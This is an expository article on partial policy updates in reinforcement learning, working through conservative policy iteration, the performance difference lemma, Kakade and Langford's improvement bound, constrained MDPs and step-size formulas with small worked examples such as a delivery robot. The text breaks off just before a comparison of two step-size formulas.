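# Partial policy updates in reinforcement learning: stability, safety and the choice of the mixing constant

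## Policies, policy updates and the mixing rule

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or machine that acts, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Learning means repeatedly replacing that policy with a better one. Textbook methods work out a policy that looks better and switch to it completely.

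A partial policy update mixes the agent's current policy, with weight 1−α, and a proposed target policy, with weight α. The mixing constant α is a number between 0 and 1. Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced the rule in this form in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, as the update step of an algorithm they named conservative policy iteration. They were worried that when an agent has only estimates of how good its actions are, switching fully to the target policy can make its performance much worse.

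### The decision process

The Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent and its surroundings. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability P(s'|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s', a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

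Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building. Its state is its position and whether it still carries the parcel. Its actions are rolling in any available direction and handing over the parcel at the customer's door. The hand-over earns a reward of 1, after which the robot parks and earns nothing more. All other actions earn 0. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a hand-over two steps from now is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and one four steps from now is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, so the robot does better by arriving sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar navigation problem as its first example.

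Suppose the robot always starts at a junction with three routes to the door: a courtyard (two steps), a corridor (four steps) and a ramp (six steps). Once on a route, it has no further choices. Under its current policy π, it takes the courtyard with probability 0.1, the corridor with probability 0.6 and the ramp with probability 0.3.

The return is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent follows π from the start:

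J(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The value V^π(s) is the same sum for an agent that starts in state s. The value at the junction is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.656 + 0.3 × 0.531 = 0.634, and since every trip starts there, the return is also 0.634. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the return is at most 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The action value is what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and goes back to π afterwards:

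Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V^π(s') ]

For the courtyard this is 0.81. The advantage compares an action with what the policy achieves in that state on average:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

The courtyard has an advantage of 0.81 − 0.634 = 0.176, and the ramp has an advantage of −0.103. The advantages weighted by the policy's probabilities always sum to zero, because the value is the average of the action values with the same weights.

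The discounted state distribution records how often a policy visits each state, with early visits counting for more:

d^π(s) = (1−γ) [ Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + … ]

The factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to 1. The robot is on the first tile of the courtyard at step 1 with probability 0.1, which gives that tile a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Under a policy that always took the courtyard, the weight would be 0.09. Changing the policy at one state therefore also changes which other states the agent visits and how often.

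Papers scale values differently. Kakade and Langford multiply every value by 1−γ, which keeps it in the same range as a single reward. Dividing by 1−γ turns their values back into plain discounted sums.

### Exact policy iteration

The classical way to improve a policy has two steps. In the evaluation step, the agent computes Q^π(s,a) for every state and action. When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, this amounts to solving a system of linear equations. In the improvement step, the agent forms a new policy π' that is greedy with respect to Q^π, meaning that in every state it takes the action with the highest Q^π(s,a). At the junction, the greedy policy always takes the courtyard. The agent then evaluates π' and repeats the process.

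With exact values this procedure never lowers the return. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) credits the result, the policy improvement theorem, to Howard's work of 1960, and Chi (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof in a few lines. The best action in a state is at least as good as the policy's average there, so Q^π(s,π'(s)) ≥ V^π(s) in every state. In other words, an agent that follows π' for one step and π from then on loses nothing. But the same inequality holds in the state where it lands, so it can follow π' for a second step and again lose nothing, and so on:

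V^π(s) ≤ E[ r₀ + γ V^π(s₁) ] ≤ E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² V^π(s₂) ] ≤ … ≤ V^π'(s)

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards the agent collects while following π'. After n steps, the part of the sum that still depends on the old policy has weight γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving the value of π'. This result is stronger than a statement about the return because the value does not fall in any state.

The procedure also converges quickly. Agarwal and colleagues show that each round shrinks the largest gap between the current action values and the optimal ones to at most γ times its previous size. By their bound, with γ = 0.9, seventy rounds bring every action value to within 0.01 of the optimum, from any starting policy and for any number of states. The procedure can stop once it reaches a deterministic policy that is greedy with respect to its own action values, because such a policy is optimal.

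The proof uses the inequality Q^π(s,π'(s)) ≥ V^π(s) at every step, so the inequality must hold in every state the new policy might reach. A table of exact action values guarantees this, but few real problems allow such a table. A robot that steers by camera has too many possible states to list, so it has to estimate action values with a function that has fewer adjustable numbers than there are states, usually a neural network. Some of the estimates will be wrong, and the action that looks best in a state may be worse than what the current policy does there. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that learning with approximate functions can diverge, produce policies that oscillate, or converge to poor policies, in some cases the worst one available. According to Kakade and Langford, a full update is guaranteed to improve the policy only if the target policy chooses a better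 action in every state.

### The mixing rule

Their alternative leaves the target policy as it is and changes how far the agent moves towards it. For every state s and action a,

π_new(a|s) = (1−α) π(a|s) + α π'(a|s)

With α = 0 the policy does not change, and α = 1 gives the full update of policy iteration. For values in between, at each step the agent follows the target policy with probability α and the current policy otherwise. The numbers for the robot at the junction, with α = 0.2, are as follows.

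| Route | Action value | Advantage | Current policy | Target policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 0.810 | +0.176 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Corridor | 0.656 | +0.022 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Ramp | 0.531 | −0.103 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The courtyard's new probability is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.28, and the probability of each of the other two routes falls to 80% of its previous value. If the target stayed the same for ten updates, the original policy's weight would fall to 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, and the robot would take the courtyard about 90% of the time.

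In this example, a partial update only slows improvement. With α = 0.2 the return rises from 0.634 to 0.669, while a full update would have raised it to 0.81. A full update works well here because the action values are exact and the robot passes the junction only once, so its choice there doesn't affect any later choice. Most problems meet neither condition.

The mixing constant does put a firm limit on how much the agent's behaviour can change in any one state. Subtracting the old probability from the new one gives

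π_new(a|s) − π(a|s) = α [ π'(a|s) − π(a|s) ]

and since two probabilities differ by at most 1, no action's probability can move by more than α. Across all actions together, the absolute changes sum to at most 2α, as Agarwal and colleagues note, because two probability distributions can differ by 2 at the most. This holds in every state, including states that the agent has never visited, and however bad the target policy is.

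### Measuring the distance between policies

Two measures of distance recur in the literature. The total variation distance in a state is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D_TV(π_new, π)[s] = ½ Σ_a | π_new(a|s) − π(a|s) |

At the junction the three changes are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06, which gives a total variation distance of 0.18. The probability of any action or group of actions therefore changes by at most 0.18. The distance from the current policy to the target is 0.9, and the mixture moves the policy exactly a fraction α of that distance. Since total variation distance never exceeds 1, a partial update moves the policy by at most α in any state.

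The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, works with ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

D_KL(π_new ‖ π)[s] = Σ_a π_new(a|s) ln( π_new(a|s) / π(a|s) )

For the robot's update, the divergence is 0.128. It is not symmetric, and exchanging the two policies gives 0.098. It is infinite when the second policy rules out an action that the first sometimes takes. For example, the divergence from the robot's current policy to its target is infinite because the target never uses the corridor or the ramp. A mixture with α below 1 avoids this problem because every action keeps at least 1−α of its old probability.

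Under Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For the robot, this gives an upper bound of 0.253, while the actual total variation is 0.18. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses the inequality to turn guarantees in terms of total variation into guarantees in terms of KL divergence, which many practical algorithms control. In those algorithms, a trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one, usually in average KL divergence, that the agent may adopt them next.

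Both distances compare policies in a single state. To compare whole policies, one must take either the largest distance over all states or the average over the states that the agent visits. The mixing rule limits the largest distance. A limit on the average is looser because it allows a drastic change in a state that the current policy seldom reaches.

### Cost limits and two meanings of "safe"

So far we have considered only reward, but in many settings the agent should also avoid certain outcomes. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that, while learning to assemble a new product, could damage itself or the plant, or hurt people working nearby. One could subtract a penalty from the reward for each such event, but somebody would have to decide how much to subtract for an injury.

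The constrained Markov decision process, for which the usual reference is a 1999 book by Altman, keeps the two apart. Beside the reward it has a cost signal C(s,a) and a limit b on the expected discounted sum of that cost:

J_C(π) = E[ C(s₀,a₀) + γ C(s₁,a₁) + γ² C(s₂,a₂) + … ] ≤ b

The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limit. There may be several cost signals, each with its own limit.

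Suppose the courtyard is crowded and the robot bumps into somebody on three out of ten crossings, always at step 1, with a cost of 1 per collision. The other routes are free of collisions. A trip through the courtyard has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The current policy takes that route one time in ten, so its expected cost is 0.027. If the limit is b = 0.1, the policy's slack, which is the distance between its cost and the limit, is 0.073. The partial update with α = 0.2 raises the expected cost to 0.076, which is within the limit, while the full update raises it to 0.27, which is far over.

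A cost limit can also make a mixed policy optimal. Without a limit, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and for the robot that policy is to always take the courtyard. With the limit, the robot's best policy is to take the courtyard 37% of the time and the corridor otherwise, for a return of 0.713. The best deterministic policy within the limit is to always take the corridor, for a return of 0.656. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) restates Altman's result that an optimal policy exists for finite problems of this kind, together with a multiplier for each limit. A positive multiplier indicates that the limit is binding. The robot's multiplier is 0.57, which means that its return would rise by 0.57 for each additional unit of permitted cost.

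Because the limit applies to an expectation, a policy can respect it and still cause collisions, as long as they are rare enough on average. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter notion. It defines a set of safe states and aims for policies whose whole trajectory stays inside it, so a robot held to that standard could not accept a few collisions in exchange for faster deliveries. It also distinguishes between states that are safe at the moment and those where safety will last under the current policy.

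"Safe" can refer to two different properties of an update. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include both when they define the field as learning to maximise the return where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". In *Safe Policy Iteration*, an update is safe if the return does not fall. This property is called monotonic improvement when it holds for every update, and it accounts for harm only if harm lowers the reward. For Achiam and colleagues, safety means that the policy stays within its cost limits, both during and after training. The robot's full update is safe in the first sense, since the return rises from 0.634 to 0.81, but unsafe in the second. Switching to the ramp for every trip would be safe only in the second sense, since it would avoid collisions but lower the return to 0.531.

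## Why a small step can improve a policy that the full step would damage

Suppose an environment has two states, s₀ and s₁, and the agent can take an old action or a new one in each. Every episode starts in s₀, where the old action ends the episode with a reward of 1 and the new action leads to s₁. In s₁, both actions end the episode, the old one with a reward of 2 and the new one with a reward of −10. The current policy always takes the old action, and the target policy always takes the new one.

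An agent can arrive at such a target through reasonable steps. Suppose it tries the new action in s₀ a few times, then follows its current policy in s₁ and earns 2. It learns that the new action in s₀ is worth 1 more than the old one. It has never tried the new action in s₁, but its value function still estimates that action's value, say at 3. Because 3 is more than 2, the greedy policy takes the new action in s₁ as well.

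(The example leaves out discounting, and its rewards go outside the usual range from 0 to 1. Adding 10 to each reward and dividing by 12 would bring them into that range without changing which α is best, since every episode pays exactly one reward.)

Now let the agent mix the two policies with weight α, drawing between them afresh at every step (an action-level mixture). The episode ends in s₀ with probability 1−α, in s₁ with the old action with probability α(1−α), and in s₁ with the new action with probability α². The return is therefore

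J(α) = (1−α) × 1 + α(1−α) × 2 + α² × (−10) = 1 + α − 12α²

| α | Chance of earning 1 | Chance of earning 2 | Chance of earning −10 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1.009 |
| 1/24 | 0.958 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 1.021 |
| 1/12 | 0.917 | 0.076 | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.720 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −1.500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 |

The return is highest at α = 1/24. At α = 1/12 it is the same as before the update, and for larger α it is lower, falling to −10 for the full update.

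The agent gains by following the target in s₀, so the gain grows in proportion to α. It comes to harm only if it follows the target again in s₁, so the loss grows in proportion to α². Halving α halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, so for small enough α the gain exceeds the loss.

How small the step must be depends on how bad the target policy can be. If the target has an advantage of g in s₀ and a disadvantage of h in s₁, the return changes by gα − hα². The best α is g/(2h), which improves the return by g²/(4h). Here g is 1 and h is 12. If the new action in s₁ gave a reward of −1,000, h would be 1,002 and the best α about 0.0005. No single positive α improves the policy for every such target, although each target has some α that does.

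The argument also holds only if g is positive. If the reward of −10 came straight after the new action in s₀, a state the agent visits in every episode, the return would be 1 − 11α. The loss would also be linear in α, and no partial update would help.

The improvement at α = 1/24 is about 0.02. An agent with a correct estimate of the new action's value in s₁ would take the new action in s₀ and the old one in s₁, for a return of 2. The partial update therefore achieves about 2% of the available improvement. It is useful only as protection against the agent's own errors.

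### Approximate values and policy oscillation

The example has one badly wrong estimate. To see what errors can do in general, suppose the agent has an approximation of V^π that is off by at most e in any state. The greedy policy looks one step ahead and ranks actions by their reward plus γ times the approximate value of the next state. This misjudges each action by at most γe. The agent may overrate the action it chooses by γe and underrate the old policy's choice by γe, so one step of the greedy policy, followed by π, can lose up to 2γe. The chain of inequalities behind exact policy iteration still works, except that each further step can lose another 2γe:

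V^π'(s) ≥ V^π(s) − 2γe (1 + γ + γ² + …) = V^π(s) − 2γe/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, a single full update can lower the return by 19.8, where the highest possible return is 100.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened a bound of this kind that Bertsekas had published in 1987. Their result shows that small errors in the optimal values cannot make a greedy policy arbitrarily bad, but it measures error by e, the largest error in any state. Methods that fit a function to data mostly control an average error, as Scherrer (2013) points out in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. In the two-state example, the average error over the states that the current policy visits is zero, while the largest error is 13.

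Errors do more damage when the update is repeated. Scherrer quotes the classical result that if an agent keeps updating indefinitely with errors of at most e, its policies may in the long run fall short of the optimum by as much as 2γe/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, this is 18. No return can exceed 10 at that discount factor, so the guarantee is uninformative.

In practice, the values tend to rise quickly over the first few rounds and then stall or swing up and down. *Safe Policy Iteration* describes this pattern as policy oscillation. Earlier work traced it to the greedy step, which is discontinuous because a tiny change in two estimates can reverse their order and move an action's probability from 0 to 1 in one update.

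The two-state agent will oscillate if its value function treats s₀ and s₁ as the same state, so that the agent must prefer the same action in both. Under the old policy, all its data come from s₀, where the new action is better by 1. It switches to the new action everywhere and earns −10. It now visits both states and measures the old action as better by 11 in s₀ and by 12 in s₁. It switches back, earns 1, sees only s₀ again, and repeats the cycle. More data would not help, because every measurement is already correct.

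With small partial updates, the same agent gradually raises p, the probability of the new action in both states, until it settles near 1/24. Averaged over the states the agent currently visits, the advantage of the target policy that always takes the new action is proportional to (1−p)(1−24p). This is positive when p is below 1/24 and negative when p is above it. The resulting return is about 1.02, the best available to an agent that cannot tell the two states apart.

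It is less clear how much oscillation matters in real applications. Wagner (2011), in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, calls greedy methods fast but well known to be susceptible to it. Bertsekas, in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, compares oscillation between poor policies to gradient methods getting stuck in poor local optima. He notes that several simple examples had already documented the problem, but the literature showed little concern about it.

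The single bad update and the endless cycle both arise from a circular problem. To know whether the target policy is an improvement, the agent needs accurate values in the states that policy would visit, but its data come from the states the current policy visits. The greedy step makes this worse because it selects the action with the highest estimate, and an estimate is more likely to be far too high where there are few data to correct it. The lecture slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* call the resulting failure an "abrupt distribution change", in which the agent fits its estimates to one set of states and the update moves it to another.

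### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford made this circularity exact with an identity that much of the later theory builds on. For any two policies π and π̃ and the same distribution of starting states,

J(π̃) − J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t A^π(s_t,a_t) ] = (1/(1−γ)) × E[ A^π(s,a) ]

In the middle expression, the agent follows π̃, and s_t and a_t are its state and action at step t. On the right, s is drawn from the state distribution d^π̃ and a from π̃. In other words, the new policy's return exceeds the old one's by the sum of the old policy's advantages along the path the new policy takes.

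The proof is short. Let the agent follow π̃ and consider the sum

Σ_t γ^t [ r_t + γ V^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t) ]

The term γ^(t+1) V^π(s_{t+1}) appears with a plus sign at step t and a minus sign at step t+1, so all the values cancel except the first, V^π(s₀). This leaves the discounted sum of rewards minus V^π(s₀), whose expectation is J(π̃) − J(π). The expected value of each square bracket, given the state and the action, is also A^π(s_t,a_t) by the definition of the advantage, so the same expectation equals the expected discounted sum of advantages, which proves the lemma. Rescaling the values multiplies both sides by the same factor, so the formula is the same on Kakade and Langford's scale.

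In the two-state example, the target's advantage over the current policy is 2 − 1 = 1 in s₀ and −10 − 2 = −12 in s₁. The current policy's actions have an advantage of zero. An agent that follows the mixture always starts in s₀, where it chooses the target's action with probability α. It is in s₁ at the second step with probability α, and there it again chooses the target's action with probability α. The lemma therefore gives α × 1 + α² × (−12), the same formula as before.

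An agent can measure A^π by following π, occasionally trying other actions, and then going back to π. It cannot measure d^π̃ this way, because that is the distribution of a policy it has not yet run. Estimating d^π̃ for every candidate policy would take a lot of resources, as *Safe Policy Iteration* observes.

Kakade and Langford therefore work with a quantity that the agent can measure, the policy advantage of the target:

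𝔸 = E[ Σ_a π'(a|s) A^π(s,a) ], with s drawn from d^π

𝔸 differs from the lemma only in that its states come from the current policy. In the two-state example, the current policy never enters s₁, so the −12 has no weight in 𝔸 and the target looks like a pure improvement.

For small α, the return changes by approximately α𝔸/(1−γ), and the substitution introduces an error of order α². A positive policy advantage therefore guarantees improvement when α is small enough, but this result does not determine how small α must be.

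### Kakade and Langford's bound

The bound comes from limiting how far the states visited under the mixture can differ from those visited under π. The target's average advantage in state s is g(s) = Σ_a π'(a|s) A^π(s,a), and m is the largest absolute value of g(s) in any state.

Take a single state first. Since the advantages of π's own actions average to zero, only the target's share counts:

Σ_a π_new(a|s) A^π(s,a) = α g(s)

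This is why the gain has a factor of α. We still need to average g(s) over the states that the new policy visits at step t.

At each step, the agent takes its action from the target policy with probability α and from π otherwise. The chance that all its actions before step t came from π is (1−α)^t, and in that case its state at step t has the same distribution as under π. After a hundred steps, this chance is still about 90% with α = 0.001, but only about 0.003% with α = 0.1.

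In the other case, which has probability 1 − (1−α)^t, the agent has left the old path at least once and could be anywhere. All one can say is that g is at least −m there. Compared with the average of g under π, which is at most m, the agent loses no more than 2m. So

(average of g at step t under π_new) ≥ (average of g at step t under π) − 2m [1 − (1−α)^t]

It remains to multiply by αγ^t and add up over all steps, as the performance difference lemma requires. The first term on the right adds up to α𝔸/(1−γ). The second contains two geometric series:

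2αm Σ_t γ^t [1 − (1−α)^t] = 2αm [ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−α)) ] = 2α²γm / [ (1−γ)(1−γ(1−α)) ]

Subtracting gives the bound:

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ (α/(1−γ)) × ( 𝔸 − 2αγm/(1−γ(1−α)) )

The right-hand side has the same structure as the two-state example, with a gain proportional to α and a penalty that grows with α² for small α. For γ = 0.9, a policy advantage of 0.1 and m = 1, it is positive up to α ≈ 0.006. At α = 1 the penalty becomes 2γm/(1−γ), which has the same form as the loss from a greedy update on approximate values, with m in place of e.

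For the two-state agent, which has just two steps and no discounting, the same argument guarantees a change of at least α − 24α², while the true change is α − 12α². The proof doubles the penalty because it assumes that the agent gives up an advantage of m when it leaves the old path and also incurs a disadvantage of m afterwards. The agent actually gives up nothing, because on the old path the episode would have been over by the second step.

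Kakade and Langford state that a two-state example attains the bound for every α, but they don't give the example. Here is one with states x and y, starting in x. The current policy earns ½ per step and stays in the same state. The target policy earns 1 in x and moves to y, where it earns 0 and stays. The target's advantage is +½ in x and −½ in y, so m is ½. Since the current policy never leaves x, 𝔸 is also ½. Under the mixture, the agent stays in x until it first takes an action from the target, and then stays in y, which is the worst case in the proof. With γ = 0.9, the current policy has a return of 5. The mixture's return peaks at about 5.10 for α ≈ 0.046, falls back to 5 at α = 1/9 and is only 1 for the full update. A better general bound must therefore use more information about the problem than 𝔸, m and γ, as later work does to justify larger steps.

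The slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* contain a shorter proof that works directly with the state distributions. If the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities sum to at most δ in every state, then the absolute differences between their state distributions sum to at most γδ/(1−γ). A partial update changes the action probabilities in each state by at most 2α in total, so it shifts the state distribution by at most 2γα/(1−γ). It also scales every advantage by α, so multiplying the shift by α and m gives a penalty like Kakade and Langford's, but with 1−γ in the denominator instead of 1−γ(1−α).

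The two penalties are nearly equal for very small α. At α = 1−γ, Kakade and Langford's is about half as large as the other, and for a full update with γ = 0.99 it is a hundred times smaller. But the shorter proof makes it clearer why a small step helps. A small step keeps the agent among states for which it has data, where the old policy's values are still a good guide.

### Conservative policy iteration

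Kakade and Langford turned the bound into an algorithm. They assume it has a procedure for proposing target policies that come within ε of the largest possible policy advantage. The algorithm also needs a way to restart the agent in states drawn from a distribution that the designer chooses, and it guarantees improvement in the average return from those starting states. The following steps use their scale, where values lie between 0 and R, the largest possible reward.

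1. Obtain a target policy π' from the procedure.
2. Estimate its policy advantage to within ε/3. Call the estimate Â.
3. If Â is below 2ε/3, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise mix the target into the current policy with α = (1−γ)(Â − ε/3)/(4R), and go back to step 1.

To make the estimate in step 2, the agent starts an episode, follows its current policy π and stops with probability 1−γ at every step, so the state in which it stops is a draw from d^π. There it takes an action chosen uniformly at random, then follows π again to estimate the action's value. It multiplies this estimate by the number of actions and by π'(a|s) − π(a|s), and averages the results over many runs. The number of runs per update is of the order of (R²/ε²) log(R²/(δε²)), where δ is the acceptable probability of a mistake anywhere in the procedure.

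The α in step 4 comes from a simplified bound that replaces m with R, the largest possible advantage. The agent subtracts ε/3 from its estimate Â to allow for estimation error. With this α, each update improves the average return by at least (Â − ε/3)²/(8R).

The stopping rule limits the number of updates. The algorithm continues only while Â is at least 2ε/3, so every update adds at least ε²/(72R) to the average return. That return cannot exceed R, so there can be at most 72R²/ε² updates, or 7,200 when R = 1 and ε = 0.1. When the algorithm stops, the true policy advantage of the last target is below ε. Because the procedure proposes targets whose policy advantage is within ε of the best, no policy has a policy advantage of 2ε or more.

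The limit on the number of updates does not depend on the number of states, but it depends heavily on the scale used to measure the policy advantage. An ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to a policy advantage of 1 in plain discounted sums if γ is 0.9, and of 10 if γ is 0.99. With γ = 0.9, stopping at 0.1 in plain sums requires an ε of 0.01, and the limit becomes 720,000 updates. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the smallest α the algorithm uses is about 0.0008.

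Every update also needs its own batch of runs, so the total number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2023) reduce this to the order of 1/ε³ in *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*.

### What the guarantee assumes

The improvement depends on a positive policy advantage and an accurate estimate of it. Both are averages over states that the current policy visits, so the agent can collect the data it needs before changing its policy. This is how conservative policy iteration avoids the circularity. Kakade and Langford show that a regression is accurate enough to produce the targets if its error for the worst action in each state, averaged over d^π, is below ε/2. A full update would need a small error in every state, and the two-state agent meets only the weaker, averaged condition.

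Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) write in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that the theory of cautious updates relies on accurate values for essentially every pair of state and action, and that its guarantees often fail once a fitted function replaces the table. This objection applies most strongly to programs that calculate the policy advantage from the fitted function. If that function is wrong, a negative policy advantage can look positive, and then even the smallest step makes the policy worse. The original algorithm measures the policy advantage with fresh runs of the current policy, so a poor function leads to poor targets and an early stop, but not to a harmful update. These measurements require a great many runs, and practical methods seldom make them.

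Eshwar and colleagues propose a version of the performance difference lemma that allows for the fitting error. They require that no fitted value exceed the reward plus the discounted fitted value one step later under the current policy. Such estimates never exceed the true values. The new lemma then gives a lower bound on how far the next policy's value exceeds the *estimated* value of the current one. This guarantees the new policy a minimum value but doesn't guarantee improvement, since the new policy may still be worse than the old one if the estimate was far too low.

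Even with perfect estimates, the bound guarantees improvement only on average over starting states. Exact policy iteration never lowers the value of any state, but a partial update can. When the two-state agent adopts α = 1/24, its expected return rises from 1 to 1.02 if it starts in s₀ but falls from 2 to 1.5 if it starts in s₁. The fall carries little weight in the return from s₀ because the agent never visited s₁ under the old policy and, under the new one, visits it in only one episode in 24 on average.

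### Comparison with ordinary approximate policy iteration

Ordinary approximate policy iteration uses the same kind of imperfect greedy step as conservative policy iteration but always makes the full update. Scherrer compared the theoretical performance guarantees of the two methods and found that the guarantee for conservative policy iteration can be arbitrarily better, but reaching it may take exponentially more updates.

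Both guarantees have the same form. They limit how far the final policy falls short of the optimum to roughly

C ε/(1−γ)²

Here ε is the error of the greedy step, now in plain discounted sums, and C is a coefficient that compares the state distribution the designer supplies for training with a second state distribution. For ordinary approximate policy iteration, the second distribution covers every state that any sequence of policies could lead to, while for conservative policy iteration it covers only the states that an optimal policy visits.

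Scherrer illustrates the difference with a starting state that has infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. No training distribution can give all of these states a substantial weight, so the coefficient for ordinary approximate policy iteration is infinite and its guarantee provides no bound. Even with only a thousand actions, some state would have a weight of at most 1/1,000, and the mismatch at that step would be at least a factor of 1,000. An optimal policy needs to visit only one of these states. A designer who knows roughly where good policies go can train there, and in the ideal case the coefficient for conservative policy iteration is 1.

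Conservative policy iteration may, however, need far more updates than ordinary approximate policy iteration to reach its guarantee. The number of updates grows with log(1/ε) for the ordinary method, while the limit for the conservative one grows with 1/ε². With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, Scherrer's formulas give 47 full updates and up to 648,000 partial ones. (The latter figure is lower than the original algorithm's 720,000 because Scherrer's version takes slightly larger steps.) If we accept a weaker guarantee for conservative policy iteration, with a coefficient similar to that of the ordinary method, the number of updates drops to the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε), which is still exponentially more.

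These numbers are a poor guide to how either method will do on a particular task. Even with a coefficient of 1, the guarantee at ε = 0.1 allows a shortfall of 20, more than the highest possible return of 10. Reducing the permitted shortfall to 2 requires ε = 0.01, which raises the limit on updates to about 65 million. The comparison does show how the two methods respond to errors and to unvisited states.

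In Scherrer's small experiments, partial updates did better than the formulas suggest. Versions with a fixed α, or with a crude search for a good α, did significantly better than full updates, and the fixed α had the best average results. Scherrer calls the original step size "very conservative" and the original algorithm very slow. Eshwar and colleagues found that conservative policy iteration learned so slowly that it performed poorly on a chain of 50 states with rewards in only two of them.

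Scherrer also describes a way to avoid the trade-off, at least in theory. The agent keeps all its greedy policies and plays them in reverse order, using the newest for the first action, the one before it for the second, and so on. Each update is a full step, but it affects only one moment in the episode. The two-state agent would take the target's action in s₀ and return to the old policy in s₁, earning 2 without any mixing. This method's guarantee is worse than that of conservative policy iteration only by a logarithmic factor, and the number of rounds again grows only with log(1/ε).

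*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014), a follow-up, confirms the conclusions about guarantees and speed, but it also shows a drawback of this method, which is that the memory it needs grows with the number of rounds. Conservative policy iteration has the same drawback because its current policy is a mixture of all the targets it has adopted. A variant that keeps only a fixed number of the most recent policies and cycles through them lets the designer trade memory against the quality of the guarantee.

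The comparison assumes that every method has a greedy step of the same quality ε. Scherrer regards this as its main limitation, because a designer can seldom control ε directly and some methods' fitting problems are harder than others'. Conservative policy iteration must fit its targets on the states its current policy visits, which change with every update, whereas ordinary approximate policy iteration can use the same training distribution throughout.

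## How the mixing constant is chosen

The bounds behind partial updates have a common form:

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ Gα − Pα²

G, which equals 𝔸/(1−γ), is the rate at which the return rises for very small steps. P is the penalty for moving into states that the current policy seldom visits. The right-hand side is a parabola in α that peaks at α = G/(2P), where it guarantees an improvement of G²/(4P), and falls back to zero at α = G/P. If G/(2P) is above 1, the agent makes a full update.

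An agent can measure G by running its current policy, so the formulas for α differ mainly in P. Halving P doubles both α and the guaranteed improvement.

### The original formula

Kakade and Langford's penalty contains m, the target policy's largest average advantage or disadvantage in any state. An agent that has not seen every state does not know m, so Kakade and Langford put the largest possible value in its place, which is 1/(1−γ) in plain discounted sums. They also replaced the factor 1−γ(1−α) with 1−γ, which is never larger. The result is P = 2γ/(1−γ)³, and the peak of the parabola is at

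α = (1−γ)²𝔸/(4γ), with a guaranteed improvement of (1−γ)𝔸²/(8γ)

(Their algorithm omits the γ in the denominator, which makes its steps slightly smaller.) With 𝔸 = 0.2, α is about 0.0006 when γ = 0.9 and about 0.000005 when γ = 0.99.

The simplification greatly reduces the improvement in the example with states x and y, where the unsimplified bound is exact. In that example m is ½, and the best α, about 0.046, raises the return by 0.095. Replacing ½ with 10, as the formula does, gives α = 0.0014, which raises the return by only 0.007.

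### Safe policy iteration

*Safe Policy Iteration* (2013, extended in 2021) bases the step size on two properties of the current and target policies instead of worst-case constants. The policy distance D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. It is twice the average total variation distance, so it lies between 0 and 2. The advantage spread S is the target policy's average advantage in its best state minus its average advantage in its worst state.

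The derivation follows the shorter proof of the original bound, with two refinements. A partial update changes the action probabilities by αD on average, which shifts the state distribution by at most γαD/(1−γ) in total. The 2013 version used the largest distance in any state here, and the 2021 version replaced it with the average. The second refinement uses the fact that a shift takes weight from some states and gives the same weight to others. The loss is therefore at most half the shift times the spread of the new policy's advantages, which is αS. Dividing by 1−γ, as the performance difference lemma requires, gives P = γDS/(2(1−γ)²), and therefore

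α = (1−γ)𝔸/(γDS), with a guaranteed improvement of 𝔸²/(2γDS)

If the formula gives more than 1, the agent uses α = 1. For γ = 0.9, 𝔸 = 0.2, D = 0.5 and S = 1, the two formulas compare as follows.

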